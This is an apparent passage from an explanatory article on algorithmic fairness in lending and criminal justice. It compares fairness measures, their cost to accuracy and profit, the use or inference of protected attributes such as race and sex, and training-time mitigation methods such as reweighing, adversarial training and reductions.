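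If a model gives only yes-or-no answers, the same method flips some of them at random, as Pleiss and colleagues describe.

Coin flips also create problems for individual applicants. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) points out that a person's odds jump at each threshold, so two applicants with almost identical scores can have very different chances. It also notes that people in one group cannot get the odds offered to the other. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) points out that an applicant may be able to ask the bank to rerun the model until it approves the loan. An applicant with a 16% chance each time would have an 83% chance of approval within ten attempts. If everyone did this, only the lower threshold would matter, and the rule would generally stop satisfying equalized odds.

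Hardt and colleagues argue that the profit a lender loses under equalized odds is a useful incentive. Without a fairness requirement, a lender may decide that predicting well for a small group isn't worth the effort, and so refuse good borrowers in that group. Under equalized odds, poor prediction for that group lowers profit from every group, so the lender has a reason to collect better data. The incentive only works if better data exist and cost less than the profit they would recover.

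### What each measure costs in the loan example

The table compares the original rule with the most profitable rule under each measure.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Accuracy | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at 0.6 | 700 | 300 | 70.0% | 1,000 |
| Equal opportunity (76% true positive rate) | 646 | 600 | 68.9% | 823 |
| Demographic parity (60% approval) | 600 | 600 | 68.0% | 800 |
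| Equalized odds (76% and 44%) | 664 | 600 | 68.0% | 768 |

For each measure, a range of rates gives the same profit. Under demographic parity, for example, any approval rate from 40% to 60% gives a profit of 800, because each extra loan to group A's 0.7 band earns 0.5 and each extra loan to group B's 0.5 band loses 0.5. The table shows the most accurate of these equally profitable options.

These fairness measures lower accuracy by only one or two percentage points, but they lower profit by 18% to 23%. Most of the lost profit comes from lending to the 300 people in group B's 0.5 band, which costs the lender 150 but leaves accuracy unchanged. Measuring only accuracy would therefore miss most of the lender's loss.

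How the measures rank by cost depends on the population and on how good the predictions are. Here equalized odds costs the most. If predictions were perfect, it would cost nothing, while demographic parity would cut profit from 2,400 to 2,000. Hardt and colleagues likewise found demographic parity the most expensive of the three on real credit scores.

### Partial fairness and the Pareto frontier

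A lender can also narrow a gap without closing it. Plotting the highest possible profit for each gap size gives the Pareto frontier, the set of rules that no other rule beats on one goal without doing worse on the other. The next table shows points between the single threshold and demographic parity. The third column shows the most the lender can earn if it must treat applicants with the same score the same way regardless of group.

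| Gap in approval rates | Best profit, separate thresholds | Best profit, single threshold | Best accuracy, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 1,000 | 1,000 | 70% |
| 30 points | 950 | 750 | 70% |
| 20 points | 900 | 500 | 70% |
| 10 points | 850 | 250 | 70% |
| 0 points | 800 | 0 | 68% |

With separate thresholds, narrowing the gap by one point lowers profit by 5, but accuracy stays at 70% until the gap is down to 10 points. The original rule is therefore on the frontier for profit but not for accuracy, since a lender could be just as accurate with a much smaller gap.

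The profit frontier is a straight line only because the example has so few bands. With a smooth score, the first lending decisions to change are for people right next to the threshold, where a loan roughly breaks even. The first steps towards parity therefore barely reduce profit, and each later step reduces it more.

Narrowing the gap with a single threshold costs much more, at 25 per point. A single threshold can close the gap only by approving everyone or no one, and either choice earns nothing. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, use a single threshold despite this cost because anti-discrimination law often rules out separate ones. Their method picks the threshold that minimizes a weighted sum of the false negative rate, the false positive rate and the gap in true positive rates. If that threshold would select more people than the institution can handle, the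 method raises it until the number is within capacity. This capacity limit set the final threshold in over 80% of the configurations they tested, so the weight on fairness made no difference to the result in those cases.

Wilms and Heitz proved more generally that every decision rule on the frontier is a set of fixed, group-specific thresholds on p. Their result covers any single fairness score based on the average benefit or harm to each group, and it considers all possible rules, including random ones and ones that use the protected attribute. The proof extends the swapping argument. If a group's rule is not a threshold, the decision maker can change the chances of approval for two sets of people so that the group's average benefit stays the same and utility rises.

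The theorem applies whether developers adjust the data, the training or the final decisions, because each technique produces a decision rule. Wilms and Heitz illustrated this with Adult, a US census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They ran an algorithm by Liu and Vicente that trains a model for both accuracy and equal selection rates, without access to the protected attribute. When the gap in selection rates had fallen to 5 points, the model was in effect using a lower threshold for one group and a higher one for the other, though the cutoffs were not sharp. It could do this because other features carry information about the group. The example covers one algorithm on one dataset, and Wilms and Heitz leave the general claim for further research.

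To find the frontier, they try many combinations of thresholds and discard every combination that another one beats. This requires only the distribution of p in each group, which is easier to estimate than each individual's p. An auditor could then measure how far a lender's actual system is from the frontier, though the result depends on the estimates. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) traces a frontier by varying the relative weight of errors in two groups, and it distinguishes the true curve from the one a designer estimates from data.

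The theorem covers only one fairness score at a time, so it does not apply to equalized odds, which combines two. It therefore does not conflict with Hardt and colleagues, who need coin flips to satisfy equalized odds.

### When the best rule refuses the strongest candidates

Some thresholds on Wilms and Heitz's frontier are upper limits, so the decision maker approves people *below* a certain chance of success and refuses those above it. This never happens with demographic parity, but it can happen with measures that count harm.

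In their example, the decision maker gains 1 from each correct approval and loses 0.5 from each wrong one, so it breaks even when an approval has a one-third chance of being correct. The person approved gains 1 if the approval is correct and loses 1 if it is wrong, as with a medical treatment that has severe side effects. The goal is for both groups to get the same average benefit. To lower the better-off group's average, the decision maker first approves everyone in that group, including people whom approval will probably harm. After that, it can lower the average further only by refusing people who would probably benefit. Refusing someone whose approval has a 0.9 chance of being correct removes 0.8 of expected benefit, and the decision maker loses 0.85. At a 0.6 chance, refusal removes only 0.2 and the decision maker loses 0.4, nearly twice as much per unit of benefit removed. The decision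 maker therefore loses least by refusing the strongest candidates.

Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, found the same pattern for predictive parity. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (2022) explains that if one group is highly qualified, selecting its best members makes its selections more reliable than the other group's can be, and selecting weaker members makes them less reliable.

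Suppose group C has 100 applicants with a 0.95 chance of repaying and 100 with a 0.8 chance, while all 900 applicants in group D have a 0.8 chance. Approving everyone would be profitable, but 87.5% of group C's loans would be repaid, compared with 80% of group D's. To satisfy predictive parity, the lender can either refuse the 100 best applicants in group C and earn 1,000, or lend to nobody in group D and earn 275.

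Even without an upper threshold, predictive parity may not help the worse-off group. In the original loan example, the lender can satisfy it by approving 125 more people from group A's 0.5 band, which lowers that group's positive predictive value to group B's 76.7%. Accuracy stays at 70% and profit falls only to 937.5, but no additional people in group B get loans.

### Do unequal error rates show unequal standards?

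Corbett-Davies and Goel reject equalizing error rates. They argue that fairness depends on whether people at the margin, just above or just below the threshold, face the same standard in every group. Error rates also reflect how many people in each group are far from the threshold, which economists call the problem of infra-marginality.

The problem can arise even when base rates are equal. Suppose two groups each have a base rate of 50%. In the first, everyone has a 0.5 chance of repaying. In the second, half the people have a 0.9 chance and half have a 0.1 chance. A threshold of 0.6 for both groups gives loans to nobody in the first and to half of the second, so the true positive rates are 0% and 90%. The gap arises because the lender's information separates good risks from bad ones only in the second group.

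A rule can also equalize error rates while holding groups to different standards. Under the equal opportunity rule in the loan example, the lender approves everyone in group B with a 0.5 chance of repaying but refuses everyone in group A with the same chance. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proposes measuring how much a rule's decisions differ from those of a single threshold on true risk. Of the 2,000 decisions in the loan example, 354 differ under equal opportunity, 400 under demographic parity and 432 under equalized odds.

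Corbett-Davies and Goel add that changing the thresholds can hurt both groups. If the costs and benefits of a decision fall mostly within a person's own community, the best single threshold for everyone is also the best for each group. Any other threshold is too strict or too lenient for the people it applies to.

This argument assumes that the original threshold balances harms and benefits for the people affected as well as for the institution, but a bank's profit-maximizing threshold may not do that. Of the 300 extra borrowers in group B, 150 would default. If a default hurts a borrower as much as a repaid loan helps one, the extra loans leave the group no better off on average. If a repaid loan helps more than a default hurts, group B gains at the lender's expense. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves accept that different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the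 long run.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) take the criticism further in the journal version of their paper. Using college admissions as an example, they argue that several popular fairness definitions would lead to a less diverse and less academically prepared class than a college could get by pursuing those two goals directly. In Wilms and Heitz's framework, by contrast, a smaller gap on the chosen measure counts as a gain in itself. Whether a parity rule is efficient therefore depends on whether parity is the goal or only a means to something else, such as more graduates from a disadvantaged group.

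Surveys offer limited evidence of what people think is fair. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate hypothetical cancer-detection models. When participants knew nothing about differences between two racial groups, they preferred equal accuracy. When they learned that models trained on each group separately had different accuracy, they often rated a model that kept the difference as fairer. This result may not carry over to decisions about loans or jail, because the researchers recruited through an engineering department, graduate dormitories and data science groups, and because better cancer detection is good for every patient.

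The main reply to the infra-marginality objection is that a single threshold is only as fair as the score behind it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make this point themselves, using a hypothetical court that wants to release every white defendant. Suppose 20% of both black and white defendants reoffend. The court uses criminal records to give black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores the records of white defendants and gives them all 20%. It then detains everyone with a score above 30%. The scores are calibrated within each group and the threshold is the same for everybody, yet the court detains only black defendants.

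A lender could use the same trick against group B by keeping the four-band score for group A and giving everyone in group B the group's base rate of 0.5. People with a score of 0.5 would repay half the time in both groups, so the score would pass a calibration test. The 0.6 threshold would then exclude all of group B, including its 500 good borrowers. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood while ignoring each applicant's finances. A lender that did this on purpose would give up the 250 in profit it earns from group B in order to discriminate. A careless lender that never collected useful data on group B would produce the same scores.

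In this case, the error rates would alert an auditor who had checked only calibration, because group B's true positive rate drops from 46% to zero. But the auditor can't tell from the gap alone whether the lender ignored useful information or whether no such information existed, as in the group where everyone had a 0.5 chance. To find out, the auditor needs the applicants' files and the model, and has to test whether a better model could separate group B's good borrowers from its bad ones.

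## Using, omitting or inferring the protected attribute

An auditor must find out which group each person belongs to before comparing error rates across groups, but many lenders don't record this. US law generally bars lenders from collecting an applicant's race or ethnicity for any credit except a mortgage. Whether such a ban makes lending fairer depends on which of four ways a lender would otherwise use the information.

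| Use | What the lender does | When it needs the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Model input | Lets the attribute change an applicant's estimated chance of repaying | At every decision |
| Group thresholds | Applies a different cutoff to each group's scores | At every decision |
| Training only | Uses the attribute in past records to shape the model, then scores applicants without it | While building the model |
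| Audit only | Decides without it, then compares the results by group | After the decisions |

A lender can combine these uses or adopt only one. It could include sex in its model and apply one threshold to everyone, or keep race out of the model and give each racial group its own threshold. Each use has different legal limits.

### Why omission leaves group information behind

The simplest policy, called fairness through unawareness, is to keep the attribute out of the model, the thresholds and the training. Its main weakness is that permitted variables can be proxies, meaning they carry information about the attribute. For example, the FICO score leaves out age but uses length of credit history, and young adults cannot have long credit histories.

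Omitting a protected attribute leaves more information about it in some cases than in others. California requires prosecutors to make some charging decisions from police reports with names, skin tone and explicit mentions of race removed. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) measured how well a model could predict an arrestee's race from reports redacted by an automated tool. The predictions were not much better than the rough guess a prosecutor could make before reading anything. However, in a county where most arrestees come from one group, a prosecutor can be fairly confident about the next arrestee's race without a report.

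Deleting the proxies too would usually reduce accuracy, because most of them also help to predict the outcome. The length of a credit history is a clue to a person's age, but a long history also gives the lender more evidence of how that person handles debt.

### When one variable means two things

A blind model, one without the protected attribute, can also misjudge a whole group. In another invented example, a lender has 800 applicants from group E and 200 from group F. A short credit history in group E usually means that other lenders have turned the applicant down, while in group F it usually means that the applicant is a recent immigrant with a steady job.

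| Credit record | Group E | Group F | Blind estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long history | 500 people, 80% repay | 60 people, 80% repay | 80% |
| Short history | 120 people, 40% repay | 60 people, 70% repay | 50% |
| Recent default | 180 people, 30% repay | 80 people, 30% repay | 30% |

The blind model averages the two kinds of short history and gets 50%, which is wrong for both groups. At the earlier threshold of 0.6, the lender refuses everyone with a short history. An aware model, which has group membership as an input, would estimate 70% for short histories in group F, and the lender would approve those 60 people. Profit would rise from 560 to 590 and accuracy from 72% to 74.4%. The approval rate in group F would double to 60%, close to group E's 62.5%.

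A blind model can also overestimate a group's repayment rate. If 70% of group E's short-history applicants repaid and 50% of group F's did, the blind estimate would be 63% and the lender would approve them all. An aware model would again raise profit by 30, but by cutting group F's approval rate from 60% to 30%.

### The argument for race-aware prediction

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a preference for fairness should change only how an institution uses its risk estimates, not how it makes them. Suppose a college has decided how many applicants to admit from each racial group. Whatever the numbers, it will want the applicants in each group who are most likely to succeed, so it needs the predictor that ranks them best. Colleges should therefore use the same predictor however much they value diversity, and differ only in their thresholds. The best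 predictor has access to race, because race can improve the ranking and a good model can ignore it where it doesn't.

In the example of groups E and F, the lender did not need an aware model. The blind score ranks group F's members in the right order, so a lower threshold for that group would have approved the same people. This does not work when different variables predict better for different groups. If test scores predict college grades better for white students, and school grades predict them better for black students, a blind model ranks some members of the same group in the wrong order, which no threshold can correct.

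The empirical test used the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988, a nationally representative survey of American students. According to Inside Higher Ed, the simulated admissions process was designed to admit as many students as possible who would earn high grades. The race-aware procedure admitted a more diverse class than the race-blind one, and fewer students who later got low grades, because the same test score corresponded to different college grades for black and white students.

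That result comes from one simulation on one generation of students. Using newer data, however, Sanchez (2025), in *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, reports that leaving race out of ACT's prediction models introduces no notable bias and may even improve fairness. ACT makes a college admissions test and has an interest in showing that its scores work without race. The two findings are still compatible, because the gain from including race depends on how differently the predictors work in each group, which can vary between datasets.

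In consumer lending, race-aware prediction can hurt the disadvantaged group by raising its predicted risk. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. The platform withheld its risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same variables, without race or gender. This blind model substantially underestimated black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's. Consistent with this, the platform's loans to black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for the other racial groups.

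Adding race and gender to the model brought its estimates into line with actual default rates in every group. With them included, approval rates would fall by 3 percentage points for black applicants and rise by 1 point for others, and the average interest rate for black borrowers would rise by 0.8 points. The AUC was 0.665 without the two attributes and 0.667 with them, so a lender that checked only overall accuracy would have missed the errors in the group estimates.

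In both the college simulation and the loan audit, knowing the attribute improves prediction, but different groups benefit because correcting an error helps whichever group it was hurting. Someone who thinks equally risky borrowers should pay equal prices would find the aware model fairer in both cases. Someone who wants to widen black borrowers' access to credit would prefer the blind model in the loan audit.

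### Training with the attribute and deciding without it

Some developers try to equalize approval rates between groups by penalizing the model for unequal rates during training. The finished model then scores people without using the protected attribute. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) show in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that this can produce strange decisions.

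In one simulation of 2,000 job candidates, past hiring depended only on experience. The women averaged 5 years of experience and the men 11, and the women also had longer hair. A model trained to equalize hiring rates between women and men nearly did so, partly by rewarding long hair, because it could favour women only through the variables it was given. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job.

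The same thing happened on a smaller scale with real applications from about 9,000 people to a computer science master's programme. Lipton and colleagues simulated past discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. Gender was hard to predict from the remaining variables, such as country of origin and research interests (AUC 0.59). The training-only method turned 43 acceptances into rejections, including those of 5 women whose applications resembled men's.

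Without any correction, the women's admission rate was 71.4% of the men's. The training-only method could raise this to 77.6% at most, while separate thresholds raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with less than 1% more accuracy lost. On five public datasets, separate thresholds always came closer to equal rates at the same accuracy. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for any given pair of approval rates, a training-only rule can at best match the accuracy of separate thresholds. The proof assumes that the decision maker knows each person's chance of the outcome exactly, which never happens in practice.

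If the other variables reveal group membership completely, a flexible enough model can reproduce separate group thresholds exactly. The census-income model that Wilms and Heitz examined came close to this without the attribute as an input. They ask whether such a model should count as discriminatory if explicit group thresholds do, and what distinction would then remain between direct and indirect discrimination. Training-only methods also give developers a perverse incentive to add variables that reveal the group but do not help predict the outcome, such as hair length, because these variables make the method perform better.

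### Sex in recidivism prediction

Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so recidivism tools that ignore sex tend to overstate women's risk. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) make this point and note that adding sex to the model typically corrects the error.

Federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to decide how to supervise people after a conviction. The PCRA leaves out sex but includes variables related to it, such as a history of violence. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarizes research showing that the tool overestimates women's recidivism. Black offenders get modestly higher scores than white offenders, mostly because they have longer criminal histories, but researchers concluded that this difference does not reflect bias in the test.

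COMPAS also overstates women's risk, as shown by the lower reoffending rate among women it rated high-risk. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes COMPAS as calibrated for gender, yet also quotes a finding that it "systematically overclassif[ies] women in high risk groupings". The Broward County figures support that finding. Corbett-Davies and colleagues list sex among the tool's inputs, so including the attribute is evidently not enough unless the model also gives it the right weight.

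Comparing errors by sex alone can hide where they are largest. *seeBias* (2025) predicted two-year recidivism for 5,278 black and white people from prior offences, current charge and age. The model overestimated risk for black women in particular. For the other three groups of race and sex, its predictions were too extreme in both directions.

The size of the error varies. In Kentucky, *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) tested a widely used pretrial score for violent crime and judged it close to calibrated for both sexes, although men reoffended slightly more often than women with the same score. The federal prison system avoids the problem by using a gender-specific tool, PATTERN. *Tailoring to a mandate* (Hamilton, 2022) reports that PATTERN's developers built and tested it on 222,970 people released between 2009 and 2015.

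### Age

Most recidivism tools use age openly and weight it heavily. In ProPublica's regression, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get a higher COMPAS score as those aged 25 to 45 with the same race, sex, criminal history and later re-arrest record. The difference by race in the same regression was much smaller.

A tool can give age too little weight. The PCRA includes age, but according to Palo Alto University, Monahan, Skeem and Lowenkamp found in 2017 that it overestimates recidivism among older offenders and underestimates it among younger ones.

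Using age to predict reoffending can widen racial gaps in false positive rates even if age predicts reoffending equally well in each racial group. Suppose that 60% of people under 25 reoffend and 40% of older people do, whatever their race. There are two racial groups of equal size, and 40% of defendants in the first are under 25, compared with 20% in the second. If a court treats only people under 25 as high-risk, the false positive rate will be 31% in the first group and 14% in the second, although their reoffending rates are only 4 points apart (48% and 44%). Dropping age would close the gap. But if the court knew nothing else about the defendants, it would have to give everyone a score of 46%, which is too low for people under 25 and too high for everyone else.

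Age can't account for the whole racial gap in COMPAS scores, because ProPublica found a gap even among defendants in the same age group.

### Gender in lending

In the loan audit by Coots and colleagues, the platform earned more from women (9.1% a year) than from men (8.3%), as one would expect given that the model without sex overestimated women's risk. Using the model that includes sex would raise women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points. Research described by the Gies College of Business (2025) also found that miscalibrated credit scores put women at a disadvantage. So in both lending and criminal justice, models that omit sex tend to overestimate women's risk.

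Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, used a large public dataset from a global fintech lender to simulate three legal regimes: a lender may collect gender and use it in its model, may collect it but not use it as an input, or may not collect it. Prohibiting the use of gender substantially increased discrimination and slightly reduced profit.

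In a simple statistical model such as logistic regression, the cause was the familiar problem of a missing relevant variable. In machine-learning models, removing gender also changed which other variables the training procedure built and selected. The machine-learning models discriminated less than logistic regression and were more profitable. This was a simulation on one lender's data, so the amounts may not carry over to other markets.

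Kelley and her co-authors argue in Smith School of Business' *AI Bias When Antidiscrimination Laws Turn Sour* that a lender barred from using gender in its model could still collect it to check the model for bias. They also found that a lender without gender data could reduce discrimination by estimating each applicant's gender from other information.

### Inferring race from a name and an address

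Auditors who have no record of race do something similar. The standard method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used to enforce fair-lending law. It starts from the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group, according to the census, and adjusts that share for where the person lives. For race r, surname s and area g, the formula is

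P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all racial groups r′ and P(g | r) is the share of group r's whole population that lives in area g.

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are black and half are white. If an area is home to 0.02% of the country's black population and 0.005% of its white population, someone there with that surname has an 80% chance of being black. If the two percentages are reversed, the chance is 20%. An extended version, BIFSG, adds first names. Both versions rely on the assumption that, within a racial group, people's names are unrelated to where they live. This assumption fails when relatives with the same surname live near each other.

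Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested BIFSG on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where people state their race when they register. They gave each voter the most probable race label. The percentages below come from their counts.

| Self-reported race | Correctly labelled | Labelled white |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Black | 64.7% | 32.3% |
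| Hispanic | 79.5% | 13.2% |
| Asian | 56.9% | 20.8% |

The method labelled 81% of voters correctly overall, but it labelled almost a third of black voters as white. To test how these errors affect an audit, Xin and colleagues matched the voters with average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and gender. Based on self-reported race, the matched premiums were $2.66 a month higher for black voters than for white voters.

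Mislabelling alone should shrink that gap. Only 74% of the people labelled black are black, and most of the rest are white, so the average for this category is $2.08 above the true white average. The people labelled white include many black voters, which raises their average by $0.37. The measured gap should therefore be $1.71.

The inferred labels produced a gap of $3.42, larger than the true one. Black voters in mostly white areas are more likely to be mislabelled as white, and white voters in mostly black areas as black, so the labels partly measure neighbourhood, which premiums depend on. After adjustment for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the inferred gap was still too large, at $2.27 against a true $1.74. For Hispanic voters, the labels understated the unadjusted gap, at $3.32 instead of $3.55.

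An auditor therefore can't assume that inferred race always understates a disparity or always overstates it. *STRATA* (2025) cites research on small-business lending in which errors in inferred race biased the measured gap in approval rates by up to 43%. It also notes that BISG often labels members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white. If lenders approve those applicants more often than others in their group, the mislabelling makes the group's approval rate look lower than it is.

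According to *ℓBISG* (2026), keeping the probabilities for each person's race, instead of assigning a single race, allows unbiased estimates of group disparities in some settings where single labels would cause bias. Coots and colleagues weighted their loan data by such probabilities and got results similar to those from single labels. But both versions start from the same names and addresses, so their agreement can't rule out a shared error.

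Marriage is one source of such errors. When a woman takes the surname of a husband of another race, BISG uses his name to estimate her race. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) shows that these mistakes don't average out if women in interracial marriages also differ from other women in the outcome being studied. That study concerns voting, but an audit of loans would have the same problem if these women repaid at a different rate from other women. Census data on intermarriage can help researchers estimate the size of the bias even when they don't know anyone's maiden name.

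Kallus and colleagues, whose 2022 work Xin and colleagues discuss, showed that auditors who infer race generally can't determine the exact size of a disparity. Kallus and colleagues' method calculates the range of values consistent with the data. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, an auditor can be more confident that a disparity exists.

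## Methods that change the data or the training, and how they compare on benchmarks

Group thresholds require the protected attribute at every decision. Pre-processing and in-processing methods need it only in training. Pre-processing methods change the training records, and in-processing methods change how the model learns from them.

| Method | What it changes | When it needs the attribute | What moves it along the trade-off curve |
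|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing (pre-processing) | How much each record counts | In training | Nothing, in the standard version |
| Adversarial training (in-processing) | How the model updates itself | In training | α, the strength of the push against the adversary |
| Reductions (in-processing) | The cost of each decision, by group | In training | ε, the allowed gap |
| Group thresholds (post-processing) | The cutoff for each group | At every decision | The allowed gap |

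A developer can also use the attribute as a model input with any of these methods. The lender then needs to know the applicant's attribute for every decision, and the results can be very different.

### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders proposed reweighing in 2012. It leaves the records as they are but makes some count more than others in training. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, describe its goal as removing any statistical link between the protected attribute and the outcome. That goal determines the weights. A record from group a with outcome y gets

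weight = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) ÷ P(A = a, Y = y).

The numerator is the share of such records expected if repayment were unrelated to group, and the denominator is the actual share. Suppose the lender in the loan example trains on 2,000 past borrowers with the same make-up as its applicants. Half are in group A and 60% of all borrowers repaid, so if repayment were unrelated to group, group A's repayers would make up 30% of the records. They actually make up 35%, so each of their records gets a weight of 0.30/0.35, or 0.86.

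| Past borrowers | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 700 | 0.86 | 600 |
| Group A, defaulted | 300 | 1.33 | 400 |
| Group B, repaid | 500 | 1.20 | 600 |
| Group B, defaulted | 500 | 0.80 | 400 |

After weighting, both groups have a repayment rate of 60%.

Reweighing's effect on lending depends on whether the model has group membership as an input. If it does, its estimates for group A's four bands fall from 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.85, 0.60, 0.39 and 0.22. Group B's rise to 0.93, 0.78, 0.60 and 0.39. A lender that approves everyone with an estimate of at least 0.6 then lends to 700 people in group A and 600 in group B. The gap in approval rates shrinks from 40 points to 10, accuracy stays at 70%, and profit falls from 1,000 to 850. Separate thresholds that produce the same gap reduce profit by the same amount, and in this example reweighing is effectively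 another way to lower the approval threshold for group B.

If the model uses only the bands, its estimates become 0.87, 0.67, 0.51 and 0.35. The lender approves the same 1,000 people as before, and the gap stays at 40 points. Real records contain proxies for the attribute, so a model without it could still shift some approvals between groups.

Standard reweighing calculates the weights directly from the data, so it gives one point on the trade-off curve. A developer who wants a smaller correction could move each weight partway back to 1.

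### Adversarial training

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models against each other. The predictor estimates the outcome, and the adversary predicts each person's group from the predictor's output. If even a strong adversary does no better than a guess based on group sizes alone, the output contains no information about the group, which is demographic parity. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so the predictor's output helps it only if that output contains information about the group that the true outcome doesn't.

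Both models learn in many small steps, each meant to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures how bad the predictions are. Let g be the direction in which a change to the predictor raises its own loss fastest, and h the direction in which it raises the adversary's loss fastest. At each step the adversary first improves its guesses. The predictor then moves in the direction opposite to

g − proj_h(g) − αh,

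where proj_h(g) is the part of g that lies along h. Subtracting this part prevents the predictor from helping the adversary while it improves its own predictions. The last term makes the adversary's guesses worse, and a larger α puts more weight on fairness relative to accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Adult census-income data, aiming for equalized odds by sex. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining gaps in error rates were not statistically significant.

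| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Much of this equality comes from new mistakes. The fairer model correctly identified only 2 more of the 590 high-earning women in the test data, but it missed 222 more high-earning men and wrongly labelled 193 more women as high earners.

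Zhang and colleagues also report that training quickly breaks down with poor settings, and that their early models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They got better results by increasing α during training while making the predictor's steps smaller. Their proof that the method achieves the chosen fairness measure assumes that training converges and that the losses have a simple shape, which they acknowledge is rarely true of neural networks.

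### Reductions

Agarwal and colleagues' method changes only the labels and weights of the training records, not the learning algorithm. It is called a reduction because it reduces learning under a fairness constraint, a hard problem, to a series of ordinary weighted learning problems.

To equalize approval rates, the method adds a charge for approving people in the group with the higher rate and gives a discount for approving people in the other. If the groups are the same size, the charge and the discount are equal. Call this amount δ, and let an ordinary mistake cost 1. With δ = 0.2, the loan example has these costs:

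| Past borrower | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | New training record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 0.2 | 1 | "Repaid", weight 0.8 |
| Group A, defaulted | 1.2 | 0 | "Defaulted", weight 1.2 |
| Group B, repaid | −0.2 | 1 | "Repaid", weight 1.2 |
| Group B, defaulted | 0.8 | 0 | "Defaulted", weight 0.8 |

Each record gets the label of the cheaper decision, and its weight is the difference between the two costs. These weights are close to those from reweighing, but the method can go on adjusting them:

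1. Train an ordinary model, with no charges.
2. Compare each group's approval rate with the overall rate.
3. Raise the charge wherever the difference is larger than ε.
4. Train a new model on the new weights and go back to step 2.

The process stops when neither new penalties nor a new model would improve the result by more than a small preset amount. The final rule is a mixture of all the models, and the lender picks one at random for each applicant.

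Suppose the model in the loan example has group membership as an input. For any δ below 0.4, the most accurate model approves group A's top two bands and group B's top three. Just above 0.4, it approves only the top band in group A and everyone in group B. A lender that uses the first model six times in seven and the second otherwise approves 65.7% of each group. Its accuracy is 68%, the same as with the best group thresholds under demographic parity.

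In this example, if the model can't use group membership, the most accurate rule with equal approval rates is to approve everyone, which is right 60% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues' method is guaranteed to find the most accurate fair rule, up to small errors, but only among the rules possible with the model's inputs.

The setting ε limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate. Two groups' rates can therefore differ by up to 2ε, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on fairness methods, points out. The method can also handle equalized odds and equal opportunity, but not calibration or predictive parity, because those last two are conditions on the people the model has selected.

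A lender that doesn't want random decisions can use a simpler version called grid search, which trains one model for each of many values of δ and keeps the model with the best trade-off. This is practical with two groups, but with four the search has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

### Early comparisons

In 2019, Friedler and colleagues compared several fairness methods on benchmark datasets. Narla (2026) reports in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that they found the methods sensitive to how the data were split into training and test records. A ranking of the methods from a single split could therefore be partly due to chance.

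Studies that introduced a new method usually found that it performed best. Agarwal and colleagues tested their reductions method on four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, giving every method the protected attribute as an input. Reductions matched or outperformed the other methods. Reweighing produced models with good trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, but often left large gaps between groups. Post-processing closed the gaps almost completely, but sometimes made more errors than an equally fair reductions model.

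*FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) builds fairness constraints into gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The researchers reported better predictions than other methods that address fairness during training (in-processing) at the same level of fairness. They dismissed adjusting a model's outputs after training (post-processing) because it needs the protected attribute at decision time and can give worse results than necessary on some data.

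### Unprocessing

A year later, one of FairGBM's developers reached a different conclusion about post-processing. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models in 11 test scenarios from six datasets and measured fairness by equalized odds. Hardt had co-written the 2016 paper that introduced post-processing for equalized odds, so the study supports his own earlier work, but the code and the results for every model are public.

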